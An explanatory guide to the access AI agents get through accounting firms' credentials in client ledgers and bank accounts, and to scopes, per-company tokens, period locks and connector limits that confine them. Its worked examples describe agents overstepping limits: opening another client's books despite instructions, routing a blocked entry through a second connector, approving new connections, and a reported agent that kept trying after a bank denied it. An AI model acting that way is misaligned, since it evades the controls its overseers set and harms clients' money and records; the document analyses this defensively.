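# AI agents with a firm's credentials in client ledgers, bank feeds, payroll and tax systems: what they can reach and how to limit the damage

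## How firms enter client systems, and what an AI agent changes

Accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax firms do most of their work inside their clients' systems, such as ledgers, document portals, bank accounts, payroll services and tax accounts. Each system holds one client's data or money. The firm needs a way into each one, so over the years it gains access to many. Law firms and other advisers have similar access to their clients' files and accounts.

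Some firms now let AI agents use that access, which clients granted expecting people to use it. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps in other systems towards a goal, such as matching a month of bank payments to invoices or preparing a pay run.

The example throughout is Corran Accounting, an invented firm with 12 staff and 150 client companies. It runs the payroll for 40 of them. Two of its clients are Mill Lane Bakery and Mill Lane Dental, unrelated businesses on the same street.

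### Four ways in

The practice login gives the broadest access. Makers of ledger software offer accountants a version of the product in which one sign-in lists every client of the firm. In the version for QuickBooks, Intuit's ledger, an administrator at the firm decides which clients each colleague can open and in what role. Intuit's *Change your team's admin access* explains that the administrator can also select many clients at once and give a colleague the same role in all of them. Corran could therefore limit each bookkeeper to a dozen clients, but someone would have to set those limits.

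In Xero, a rival ledger, by contrast, an administrator's login can reach everything the practice manages until someone restricts it. In Xero's *User access*, a thread on the company's public ideas forum, a firm with more than 15 administrators complained that each new one automatically received full permissions over every linked client file, and that some clients were angry to find strangers in their user lists. Xero replied that finer permissions were coming, but that administrators would keep automatic access to the organisations a practice owns. According to a reply in Xero's *XPM*, another thread on the forum, a practice can override the default from the staff member's record.

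Where the client owns the ledger subscription, each adviser usually gets a separate user account. The client invites Corran's bookkeeper by name, and she gets her own sign-in. In Xero's *User Access*, users asked for a way to give the whole practice access, so that a replacement could take over when a contact left, and Xero said it was exploring the idea. Each account gives narrow access, but the accounts accumulate. One user on Xero's forum said that staff often need access for only a day or a month, and that quite often nobody revokes it. This is one comment, not a measurement, though anyone who has audited a user list will probably recognise the problem.

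Both kinds of account normally require a password and multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Both checks happen mainly at sign-in and do little to control what the bookkeeper, or software driving her browser, does once the session is open.

Some clients give the firm their own password, typically for a bank or a supplier portal that has no version for accountants. The system then cannot distinguish the firm from the client, so Corran can do whatever the owner can do, and the activity log shows the owner's name. If the account uses multi-factor authentication, the client reads the code out over the telephone or registers one of the firm's phones, and either practice defeats much of its purpose. The client must change the password and remove any device the firm has registered to end the firm's access.

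The remaining way in is a software connection. It relies on OAuth, a standard by which a user grants software limited access to an account without giving it the password. Intuit's *Set up OAuth 2.0* describes the sequence for QuickBooks:

1. The software sends the user to Intuit's own site, where the user signs in.
2. A page there shows the name of the software and the company it wants to connect to, and the user agrees or declines.
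3. If the user agrees, Intuit sends the software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for two tokens.

An access token is a string that a system issues so that software can act there without the user's password. A refresh token is a longer-lived string that the software exchanges for new access tokens. Each access token carries one or more scopes, which the issuing system defines and which set the kinds of data and action the token covers. One example is Intuit's scope for accounting data, and the next section covers how much it permits. If the software later needs another scope, the user has to consent again.

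According to Intuit's *Authorization FAQ*, an access token works for one hour. A refresh token lasts 100 days, but each use extends the period, up to a limit of five years. According to Xero's *Custom Integration*, its access tokens last 30 minutes. These short lifetimes help if an access token leaks, but they hardly limit the connection itself, because the software renews its access without anyone's approval. An Intuit connection that Corran approves in 2026 and then forgets could run until 2031, provided the software uses it at least once every 100 days.

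Each QuickBooks token belongs to one company, which Intuit identifies by a number. *Multi-Company Support in Accounting Integrations*, documentation from Apideck, which sells a common interface to many ledgers, confirms that QuickBooks Online needs one authorisation per company. If all of Corran's clients used QuickBooks, somebody would have to click through the consent page 150 times, and the software would hold 150 refresh tokens. The database that stores them would open every client's books. That makes it a firm-level credential, meaning a login, key or set of tokens that opens the systems of many of a firm's clients, and it deserves as much care as the practice login.

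The documentation of WorkflowMax, a job-management program, describes a request that lists the Xero organisations for which a given access token is valid, so one token can cover several companies. Xero also offers a connection limited to a single organisation. Corran has to find out which type a given product uses, since the consent page may not make it obvious.

### How an agent reaches a ledger

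A language model produces text, so to act on a ledger it needs a connector, software that exposes a client system to an agent as a list of callable tools, such as "list unpaid invoices" or "create a bill". Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Those downloads come from programmers and their build systems, so they don't show how many accounting firms run such a connector.

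Tools under the Model Context Protocol (2026) are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own judgement. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it does not require applications to ask a person for approval, or prescribe how they should ask.

Permission has to be controlled on two links, from the agent to the connector and from the connector to the ledger. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Where a connector does use it over the web, the connector must reject any token that was not issued for it and must not pass such tokens along. It therefore needs a different credential for the second link. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP had not fully standardised this link and that developers often built their own solutions.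 Restricting the agent's token protects Mill Lane Dental very little if the connector holds credentials for all 150 clients and makes no checks of its own.

The specification builds in least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Client software should request only the scopes necessary for the intended operation. When a token's scope is too small, the connector should refuse the request with an error that lists the missing scopes. Software acting for a user should then request a wider token. That is reasonable for an ordinary application, but an agent may get the wider access because a tired bookkeeper clicks "allow".

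### What is different about an agent

Corran's bookkeepers already have wide access, and most days nothing goes wrong. Much of the reason has nothing to do with permission settings. A bookkeeper knows that the bakery and the dentist are different businesses, she would lose her job for browsing a client's wages out of curiosity, and she can only work in one ledger at a time. A fixed script has no such judgement, but a script written to download the bakery's bank lines every night will do only that, however wide its credentials, unless someone changes the code. Someone who stole the credentials could do more with them.

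Both kinds of restraint are weaker in an agent. One reason is that it reads material that strangers wrote. South contrasts conventional software, where clicks and forms record a clear choice by the user, with an agent, which must work out what somebody wants from scanned invoices and forwarded email threads. Text in such material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection. A bookkeeper reads the same invoices but is unlikely to mistake a line at the foot of one for an order from her employer.

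An AI agent also chooses its own steps. Wolters Kluwer's *Agentic AI and the future-ready accounting firm* (2026) presents this as the selling point, because scripts can break when a screen or an input changes, whereas agents adapt and correct themselves. Wolters Kluwer sells software to these firms, but the contrast is fair, and the company concedes that many tools marketed as agentic are closer to scripted automation. The same adaptability means that an agent denied access may look for another way in, where a script would usually stop. Because nobody can list an agent's steps beforehand, nobody can say exactly which permissions it will need, and the easy choice is to grant broad access. South lists this as an unsolved conflict with least privilege.

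An agent can also work much faster than a bookkeeper. Suppose a monthly reconciliation takes a bookkeeper half an hour per client. All 150 clients would take her 75 hours, about two working weeks, during which she or a colleague would have time to notice that something looked odd. An agent that needed three minutes per client would finish overnight, in seven and a half hours. If it misreads a rule at the start, it can repeat the error in 150 ledgers before anyone arrives in the morning. And if one run covers many clients, the model may still be working from text that includes the bakery's figures when it opens the dentist's books.

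Wolters Kluwer advises that agents inherit the same role-based controls as the people they act for. An agent should never see what its user may not see, so this is a sound upper limit, but it is weak as the only one. The firm gave the bookkeeper her role based on her judgement and the pace at which she works, and the agent inherits the role without either. South also points out that systems often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, so Corran may not be able to tell afterwards which of the two changed an entry.

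### Instruction and confinement

An agent's reach is every client and action its credentials allow, whatever its instructions. An agent is confined when something outside the model blocks it from going beyond the permitted client and actions, even if an instruction or error leads it to try. The instruction "Work only on Mill Lane Bakery" may work nearly every time, particularly with a good model, but it doesn't reduce the agent's reach.

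This example runs the same task twice. Corran wants an agent to reconcile the bakery's bank account for September, which means matching every line of the bank statement to a ledger entry and explaining whatever doesn't match.

In the first run, the agent works in a browser where a bookkeeper with a role in all 150 ledgers has signed in to the practice login. Its instructions name the bakery and forbid it to open any other client. It opens the bakery's books and matches all but one of the payments. It searches for the missing invoice, finds "Mill Lane" in the client list, opens the dental practice's books, and marks a bill for a similar amount as paid. The ledger accepts the change because the request comes from a user with permission to make it. South warns that agents that operate a screen bypass the permission controls that apply to software connections, so no token scope blocks the change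 either. The instruction was the only safeguard against changing the dentist's books, and the agent misapplied it.

In the second run, a program with no language model in it looks up the bakery's QuickBooks token and starts a connector that holds only that token. The agent gets the same instructions and makes the same mistake of requesting the dental practice's bills. QuickBooks rejects the request because the token belongs to the bakery's company, so the agent has to report one payment that it could not match. The bookkeeper spends five minutes on it the next day.

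The second agent is confined to one client. The token's scope determines which actions it can take there, and it may still be able to enter a wrong bill in the bakery's books. If the connector holds all 150 tokens and lets the model name the company in each call, the agent can again reach every client, even though each token covers a single company. The agent may also be connected to the wrong company. Workshop Software's *How Xero OAuth and connection management works* warns that its product selects the first organisation on the list when a Xero login has several, so a customer may connect the wrong one without noticing and give the agent access to that company's books instead.

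A login can also confine an agent, if Corran's administrator creates a user for it and assigns that user only the bakery. An agent's reach depends on all the credentials it can use. If the second agent could also open a browser on the bookkeeper's computer, with the practice login still signed in, its one-company token would no longer limit it to one company.

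## What a connection to a client's ledger permits

When the confined agent asked for the dental practice's bills, Intuit refused because the token belonged to the bakery's company. It would have accepted almost any accounting request about the bakery, including a wrong one. Xero and MYOB, a ledger maker in Australia and New Zealand, limit access differently, and all three have rules that a firm can easily misread.

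### Connecting an app to QuickBooks Online

Suppose Corran buys a bookkeeping agent from a small software company that has already registered it with Intuit as an app. Intuit gave the app an identifier and a secret, and the company selected the accounting scope and listed the web addresses to which Intuit may send users back.

When a bookkeeper clicks "connect", the app sends her browser to Intuit with the app's identifier, the scopes it is requesting, a return address and a random value. Intuit sends the random value back unchanged so that the app can detect a forged reply. The consent page shows her the names of the app and the company and the types of data requested. If she agrees, Intuit sends the app a one-time code and the company's number, called the realm ID. To exchange the code for tokens, the app must present its secret, which proves its identity.

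From then on, every request the app makes has the company's number in its address and the access token in its header. Intuit checks that the two belong together and that the scope covers the data. The bookkeeper could not specify which months the app may change or how large an entry it may post, because the authorisation request has no field for either. It also has no field for whether a language model will choose the entries.

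The choice of scopes is just as limited. In August 2026, Intuit's *Learn about scopes* listed one scope for accounting data, one for Intuit's payment processing service and one for details of the user's identity. The accounting scope has no read-only version. A copy from January 2026 also listed scopes for a newer programming interface, including two read-only ones for the definitions of custom fields and employees' pay types, so Intuit can issue read-only tokens for some data.

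If Corran wants an agent that only lists the bakery's overdue invoices, the agent's connection will also let it post a journal entry, an adjustment made directly to the accounts. Intuit's advice to developers to request scopes gradually, as features need them, is good, but it doesn't narrow this access because the first request for any accounting data covers all of it.

### How Xero and MYOB narrowed the grant

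Xero used to have much the same problem. Its old transactions scope gave software read and write access to bank transactions, credit notes and invoices together. A user complained in *Create more granular accounting scopes*, a thread on Xero's ideas forum, that letting software create sales invoices also meant giving it access to every bank transaction.

Under Xero's *Granular Scopes*, apps created on or after 2 March 2026 must use narrow scopes in place of the broad ones. In Apideck's comparison, the old transactions scope is split into four, covering invoices, payments, bank transactions and manual journals. The reports scope is replaced by separate scopes for individual reports, such as the trial balance. The Xero documentation from StackOne, which links AI platforms to business software, lists the narrow scopes in pairs, so that the invoices scope, for example, also has a read-only version.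 For the overdue invoices, Corran could choose an agent that requests the read-only version, and Xero would block any attempt to change them.

Even the narrow scopes are fairly broad. Apideck lists bills, credit notes and purchase orders under the invoices scope, so an agent that raises the bakery's sales invoices can also enter a bill from a supplier, which someone may later pay.

Older apps have until September 2027 to move to Xero's new scopes. The change can give a false sense of safety, because Xero does not apply the new scopes to existing tokens. The developer has to change the authorisation link, and each user has to consent again. Even then, the new consent adds to the scopes the user granted before and does not replace them.

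Say Corran connected a reporting tool to the bakery's Xero file in 2024, under the old transactions scope. In 2026 the vendor updates its link to request only invoices, and the bookkeeper approves the request. The connection now has both scopes, so the tool can still write bank transactions, although the bookkeeper reasonably believes she has narrowed its access because the consent page showed her a short list. The developer can remove the connection through Xero's interface, which forces the user to reconnect. Corran should then test the new connection by requesting bank transactions. If the old grant is gone, the request will fail with an insufficient-scope error.

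New apps can also end up with wide access because they request it by default. The sample request in Databuzz's *Changes to Xero Accounting API Scopes* covers invoices, payments, bank transactions, manual journals and several reports. CData, which sells a general-purpose Xero connector for programmers, requests a similar set by default. A wide default makes commercial sense because neither vendor can know which features a customer will use. Both products let the customer edit the list, but if a finished product hides that setting, Corran can only accept or decline the whole request.

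Since 29 June 2026, Xero has also rejected certain requests if the user who authorised the app lacks the matching role in Xero (Duncan, 2026, *Changes to Xero Accounting API Scopes*). For example, a request to create or change a contact's bank details needs the bank account administrator permission, even when the change is part of an invoice. For Corran, the choice of who authorises the agent therefore affects what it can do, and a connection authorised by a junior bookkeeper can be safer than one authorised by a partner.

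The check may not cover new contacts. According to Datamolino's *Why can't I edit a supplier's bank account details?*, a help page for a product that feeds documents into Xero, users without the permission can still enter bank details when they create a contact, but Duncan's description suggests that Xero would refuse this too. If Datamolino is right, an agent that cannot change the flour supplier's account number could still create a second contact for the same supplier with a different number.

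MYOB's change mostly affects which clients a consent covers. Crichton's *New MYOB authorisation steps March 2026*, a support page for a reporting product, describes the old and new rules. Previously, any user of a company file could approve an app, and the approval covered every online file that user could open. One click by a Corran bookkeeper with 20 MYOB clients would have connected all 20. Now an administrator of the file has to approve the app, the approval covers only the selected file, and MYOB asks for renewal every year.

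Crichton gave March 2026 as the deadline, but Swiftpos, a maker of point-of-sale software, passed on a notice to its customers that MYOB would remove the old company-file scope on 1 September 2026. Databuzz's *Changes to MYOB API Scopes* gives the same date and adds that MYOB no longer sends apps a list of the user's cloud-hosted files.

MYOB also split its data by area, and MYOB's *Granular Data Scopes* (2025) tells developers to request only the minimum that each feature needs. But the areas are large, and MYOB's *sme-general-ledger* (2025) describes read and write access to all general ledger data. The payroll scope also combines read and write access. An agent that uses the general ledger scope to get the bakery's profit and loss report can also change the bakery's accounts. Because of the rule about administrators, Crichton suggests giving a user the administrator role temporarily so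 that she can approve the connection, but somebody then has to remember to remove the role.

The table compares what an agent can do under each arrangement, including a browser with no token at all.

| Access | Clients covered | Read | Create and change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks Online, accounting scope | One company per token | All accounting data | All accounting data, including bills, payments and journal entries | Comes with write access |
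| Xero, old transactions scope | Each organisation the user connected | Invoices, bills, payments, bank transactions, manual journals | The same records | Comes with write access |
| Xero, new invoices scope | Each organisation the user connected | Invoices, bills, credit notes, purchase orders, quotes | The same records | Comes with write access |
| Xero, read-only invoices scope | Each organisation the user connected | The same as the new invoices scope | Nothing | Nothing |
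| Xero, scope for a single report | Each organisation the user connected | That report | Nothing | Nothing |
| MYOB, general ledger scope | One company file | Accounts, budgets, tax codes, journals, financial reports | General ledger data | Comes with write access |
| Browser signed in to a practice login | Every client the user can open | Whatever the user can see | Whatever the user can change | Whatever the user can delete |

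None of the three ledgers has a scope that lets software create records but not edit them, or a separate scope for deletion. So an agent with write access can delete any record that the ledger allows software to delete. Corran might want an agent to add draft bills but not to edit last week's, and the consent page combines the two in one permission.

### Why 150 narrow tokens do not confine an agent

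Each QuickBooks token belongs to one company, but whether an agent using these tokens stays with one client depends on who chooses the token.

A connector might store the tokens for all 150 clients in a table, next to each company's number, and give the agent a "create bill" tool with fields for the company, the supplier and the amount. If the agent is entering a bill for the bakery but fills in the dental practice's number, the connector looks up the dental practice's token and sends the request to Intuit. Intuit accepts it because the company and the token match.

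Intuit's check would catch a connector that used the bakery's token on the dentist's books, but this connector always fetches the token that matches the company the model has named. Keeping clients separate therefore depends on a single field that the model fills in.

Some real connectors leave this choice to the model. One in Anthropic's directory for Claude has a tool that lists the user's businesses and another that selects one. This is convenient for an owner with two companies, but at Corran the first tool would give an agent the names of other clients, and the second would open their books.

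Switching between clients is even simpler in Xero, where one token can cover several organisations and a separate header in each request specifies which one to use. An agent that controls the header can therefore move between clients with a single token. MYOB's removal of the file list makes it harder for an app to discover clients that nobody has connected, but it doesn't affect those already connected, because the app can keep its own list. Databuzz's product, for instance, now creates a record of each company file as the user authorises it.

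The remedy is to stop the model from setting the company field, as in the second run of the bakery's reconciliation, where a fixed program chose the token. With Xero, the program must also set the header, or the firm must make a separate connection for each organisation.

Some jobs need access to more than one client's ledger. Pilot (2026), a bookkeeping company, announced a connector that attaches several QuickBooks companies to the same agent, and gave the example of an entry between two companies in one group. If the owner of Mill Lane Bakery also had a wholesale company, Corran would need to load only those two companies' tokens for such an entry, not 150.

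### Why a practice login opens every client

An agent that drives a browser does not use a scope, and the practice login lets it open any client on the list with one click. In the first run of the reconciliation, the ledger limited the agent only by the bookkeeper's role in each client's books. A firm usually gives a bookkeeper a wide role so that she can cover for colleagues.

An agent working in a signed-in browser can also use screens that a software connection may not expose, such as user lists, settings and the page for approving new apps. If the agent reaches Intuit's or MYOB's approval page while an administrator is signed in, nothing in the authorisation sequence distinguishes its click from hers. An agent that hits a problem in one connection could therefore approve another, which would keep working after she closed the browser. Additional sign-in checks might stop the agent, but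 they might not be repeated in a session that has already passed them.

If the agent had its own user account with only the bakery assigned to it, it could not reach the other clients. It could still do everything its role allows.

### What connectors add

Connector makers have begun to add limits that the ledgers lack. These limits are useful, but they differ in what they restrict and which program enforces them.

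Dext makes software that collects receipts and invoices for accounting firms. According to The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry, Dext's connector lets a practice ask questions about its Dext data through Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot. The connector can't make changes, and it shows only what the user can already see in Dext. Dext holds the data and runs the connector, so its systems can enforce both limits.

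The connector limits what an AI application can do much more tightly than which clients' data it can access. Its advertised uses include asking which clients have the lowest health scores or took the most hours last month, and those questions require data from the whole practice. If a Corran bookkeeper can access 150 clients in Dext, so can her AI application. It can't post a wrong entry in the dentist's books through this connector, but it can put the dentist's cash position into a note meant for the baker. The answers also pass through the AI provider, whose data policies then apply to client information.

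Meridian, the accounting product behind Pilot's connector, gives more access to the ledger. Its QuickBooks connector can create and modify invoices, bills, payments, transfers and journal entries. The user chooses read-only or read-write access for each company, a choice that Intuit's scopes do not provide. This setting suits the overdue-invoices case well.

Intuit has no read-only accounting scope, so the token held by Meridian's connector can still write when the setting is read-only, and the connector itself must block changes. Pilot's announcement doesn't describe how it does this, but there are two obvious ways. The connector can withhold its writing tools from the agent, or it can check the setting when a request comes in. Either can work as long as the code is correct and the agent can't reach the token or the settings page.

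Pilot says the free connector has no review process or shared access, and that only one connector user can reach a given client company. So a bookkeeper using it in read-write mode shouldn't expect a colleague to see an entry before it reaches the books.

Such limits can change quickly. When Digits, which makes its own ledger, launched its connector in April, it described all access as "read-only by design" (Digits, 2026). In October it launched a version that can write, built on a new feature called Locked Periods, according to the trade press report *Digits Launches Write MCP* (O'Bannon, 2026). Corran might have approved the April product for every client because it was read-only. Anthropic warns users of its directory that it cannot verify that a connector's tools won't change, so a firm has to repeat its check after updates.

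A period lock stops changes to entries dated in a month or year that the firm has closed. Suppose Corran finishes the bakery's August accounts, files the sales tax return from them and locks the month. If the agent tries in September to move an August flour invoice to a different category, the lock blocks the change. The August books still match the return, and the agent has to leave the question to a person.

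The lock very effectively limits how far back a mistake can reach, which matters because an unnoticed change is most likely to cause trouble with a tax authority or a lender when it is in a closed month. It doesn't protect September, which has to stay open while the agent works on it, so an agent that misreads the bank feed can fill that month with bad entries. If the agent opens the dental practice's ledger by mistake, it can change that company's open month as well.

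Digits owns both the ledger and the connector, so it can place the lock in the ledger, where it would apply to any request. According to O'Bannon's summary, closed books stay protected while agents work, which is consistent with that design but doesn't confirm it. Corran should ask Digits whether the lock also applies to people in the browser and to other software, and who can lift it. A lock that senior accountants can bypass would not stop an agent using a senior accountant's session.

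### When the agent has another way in

Suppose Corran sets the bakery to read-only in Meridian's connector. The bookkeeper's AI application also has an older QuickBooks connector, which a colleague set up in the spring for entering bills. The model gets the tools of both connectors in one list. When it finds a missing bank charge and Meridian's connector blocks the entry, it adds the charge through the older connector. Neither connector has malfunctioned, and Intuit accepts the entry because the read-only setting exists only in Meridian's connector.

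Limits that the ledger enforces can fail in the same way. Xero enforces an app's read-only scope only on that app's connection, so an agent that can also use a second app with write access can still change the ledger.

Limits set on a user account or in the ledger itself apply more widely. If an agent has its own user account, that account's limits apply in the browser and in any app that relies on its permissions. A period lock in the ledger applies to changes from any tool, unless someone with permission lifts it. Neither helps if the agent can use a colleague's login.

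Corran can test a limit before relying on it, without touching a client's books. Intuit offers sandbox companies and Xero has a demo company. A member of staff connects the agent's usual tools to the test company, asks the agent to create a bill it should not be able to create, and notes which program blocks it. An insufficient-scope error from Xero means the ledger blocked the bill. If the request never reached the ledger, the connector blocked it, and the tester should then try the same bill through every other connector and browser session the agent can use.

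## Bank feeds, bank logins and the power to move money

The limits described so far protect the bakery's books, where someone can correct a wrong entry, but money that has left its bank account is harder to get back. What an agent can do with that money depends on the kind of access it has. Staff may say that a client is "connected to the bank" when they mean a feed into the ledger, a data-sharing connection or a login to online banking, and only some of these can be used to make payments.

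### What each kind of access stores

A bank feed copies transactions from a bank account into the ledger. The ledger's maker, or a company working for it, holds whatever credential is used to fetch them. An agent needs only the copies to reconcile the bakery's account in QuickBooks. Its QuickBooks token doesn't include the bank credential, so the agent can put a payment in the wrong category but can't use the feed to pay anyone.

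Some ledgers, however, offer a bill-payment service linked to the same bank account, and an agent that can use it can spend money without touching the feed. Some banks also accept payment instructions from accounting software. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, the bank may let customers use programs such as QuickBooks Desktop to download transactions and start bill payments. Customers have to telephone the bank to disable a feature. If Corran set up such a link years ago to download statements, it should check whether the link also allows payments.

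A data-sharing connection sends account data from the bank to another company, often through an intermediary such as Plaid, which links apps to many banks. According to Mother Jones, users either give Plaid their bank login or approve access in the bank's portal.

If the bakery's owner approves the connection at her bank, she doesn't give her password to the app or the intermediary. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, for example, a business or consumer customer proves her identity to the bank, accepts the terms and chooses which accounts to share. In connections of this type, the intermediary or the app usually stores a token that the bank can cancel. If the bank accepts the token only for data requests, an agent can't use it to make payments.

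A read-only connection can still reveal a lot. Wells Fargo's definition of the shared data covers balances, transaction history, tax data, income and almost anything else the customer could see by signing in, although some data and accounts are unavailable. The receiving company keeps its own copy and uses it under its own terms. In the US, an account number and the bank's routing number are enough to set up a direct debit with many billers, so a connection that reveals both gives an agent some of what it needs to take money that way.

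Wells Fargo keeps sharing a customer's data until the customer tells it to stop, so cancelling the app is not enough. Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, has begun to let customers choose whether sharing lasts six months, one year or "always", starting with personal accounts, according to *Chase Consent Duration Changes*, a help page from the wealth-management company Empower. Where a client's bank offers the choice, Corran should recommend a fixed period so that a forgotten connection expires.

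If the owner instead types her bank password into the intermediary's form, the intermediary stores the password and its software signs in as her to copy the data. The app may receive only transactions, but the intermediary, or a thief who stole the password from it, could still use the password to make payments. The bank does not keep such a connection read-only, so the client depends on the intermediary's code and security.

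An online banking login gives an agent access to the account itself, including the ability to make payments if the login allows them. Copies of the client's password may be stored in Corran's password manager, in a browser and on the servers of the company that runs the agent. Once someone has signed in, the browser stores a session cookie, a small file that keeps them signed in, so an agent working in that browser doesn't need the password.

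Wells Fargo's May terms allow up to $50,000 per bill payment from an ordinary checking account, which can be a large sum for a small business. They generally don't cap the number of payments, although the bank may impose lower limits. Even if the bakery requires two signatures on its cheques, Wells Fargo waives that rule for electronic transfers, so one authorised person can make them alone.

### What US banks did in October 2026

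In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a consumer AI assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. Within weeks, several large US financial companies announced limits on agents that sign in with a customer's credentials. The most detailed comparison of these limits is a legal update in the National Law Review, which covers 13 to 20 October. The table below adds Bank of America and Morgan Stanley from other reports.

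| Institution | Position on outside agents | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data through intermediaries such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions on its platforms | Read-only data through certain intermediaries |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can read but not move money |
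| Bank of America | Limits their access to consumer deposits | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block them, according to unnamed sources | No arrangement reported |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms from 24 November | Use at the customer's own risk |

The National Law Review's text counts four institutions that chose a "hard block" and treats Wells Fargo as a separate case. Its table lists only three, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab, with Wells Fargo in the remaining row. The payments news site PYMNTS also counted four, including Bank of America, which may explain the difference.

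Bank of America's measure seems less absolute, however. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* describes a temporary limit while the bank develops protocols for deciding who is liable for a payment authorised by AI. It is therefore safer to say that three institutions have publicly refused these logins.

Wells Fargo reserves the right to restrict or block particular AI tools and warns that it may treat their requests as the customer's own (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Citi, Citizens and PNC also changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

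Schwab's planned connections will use the Model Context Protocol, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab will have to block transactions through permissions in its own systems. Intuit, by contrast, doesn't enforce the read-only setting in Meridian's connector.

There is much less evidence of what agents have done in customers' accounts. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited unnamed people who said that banks had detected agents using customers' logins to operate in their accounts. They said some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The report did not give the number of accounts or describe any particular transfer.

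A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This does not rule out that the bank had seen agents doing what their users asked. Gulf News, drawing on Axios and Reuters, found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* noted that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

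The reports give a number for only one of these institutions, Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocked agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to the National Law Review, while PYMNTS put the figure at dozens. Either number is small for a large brokerage and includes only the attempts that Schwab recognised.

### Why a bank cannot see who is using the password

When a client shares her bank password and the code from her phone, a firm or agent that logs in with them looks like her to the bank. According to the National Law Review, the agent then has her permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate record in the bank's logs.

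Banks can look for other signs of an agent. Wells Fargo's agreement allows it to collect details of the customer's device, network address and location. A sign-in from a data centre, or a form filled in faster than anyone can type, might reveal an agent. These signs are weakest when the agent works in the customer's own browser, because the device, network address and location are all the customer's.

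Even if the bank detects that software is using the account, it can't see what the customer asked the software to do. If an agent in the bakery's account pays £900 to a supplier the bakery has never paid before, the bank receives the same instruction whether the owner requested the payment or the agent misread an invoice.

Mills's sources said that many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity. A banking-industry source told Reuters, according to Gulf News, that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. Both could be right, since it is easier to recognise automated behaviour than to work out whether a customer wanted the result.

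The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* describes a test in which the newspaper told Muse to access an existing account at OCBC, a Singapore bank. The agent at first got a page denying it access, but it kept trying without further prompting, reached the login page and asked the reporter for her credentials. The article doesn't say whether OCBC would have stopped the agent after that, and one test proves little about other banks.

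Banks had this problem before language models became common. In Bloomberg News' *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*, the founder of a startup that logged in to customers' accounts to dispute fees said companies like his could easily get round a block. Banks wanted such apps to use a programming interface that limited how much data they could take and how often.

Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. That could help banks treat agents differently from people, but only when the agents' makers have adopted the protocol.

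### The banks' interest in deposits

Banks have a commercial reason, as well as security, to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent could move a household's spare cash into one of those accounts every week, which few people would do themselves. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, warned that this could erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund lending.

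According to The Paypers, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. The estimate assumes that the banks would have to pay the rate on every dollar, which is unlikely because customers need some of the money for bills.

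JPMorgan is also building its own product, Smart Cash, which sweeps customers' money between accounts, according to PYMNTS. So the bank doesn't object to automated transfers as such. An outside agent, though, might send the money to a competitor, and JPMorgan would have no control over the agent's errors.

The security argument would hold even if deposits were not at stake, because a shared password gives an agent every payment power the customer has. The commercial motive matters more for what happens next, because a bank could build a safe channel for agent payments and still have a reason to keep it closed. Corran therefore shouldn't plan on one opening soon.

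### Whether the law separates reading from paying

The US rule that might have settled how outside software reads bank accounts is not in effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued it in October 2024 under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The rule required banks to share that data, through programming interfaces, with third parties the consumer had authorised, and barred banks from charging for this access. It was meant to move apps away from using customers' passwords.

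Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau had already reopened the rule in August 2025, and a year later it sent a proposed replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations. One open question is who counts as a consumer's representative, and the answer could determine whether an AI agent qualifies.

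Fees are the other main dispute. The CFPB is moving to lift the ban on charging third parties for data access (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

A new rule might do little for Corran directly, because Section 1033 protects consumers and most of the firm's clients are companies. Their access depends on what their banks choose to offer. Wells Fargo, for example, opens its data-sharing service to businesses.

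The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 explicitly separate reading account data from starting payments. An account information service gathers data from a customer's payment accounts, and a payment initiation service starts a payment from the customer's account when the customer asks. A company with permission only for account information may not start payments.

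Both kinds of provider must identify themselves to the bank when they connect. An information provider may read only the accounts that the customer has designated. A payment provider may not change the amount or the payee. For an online payment, the bank usually must ask the customer for authentication tied to the specific amount and payee. Exceptions include small payments and payees the customer has marked as trusted.

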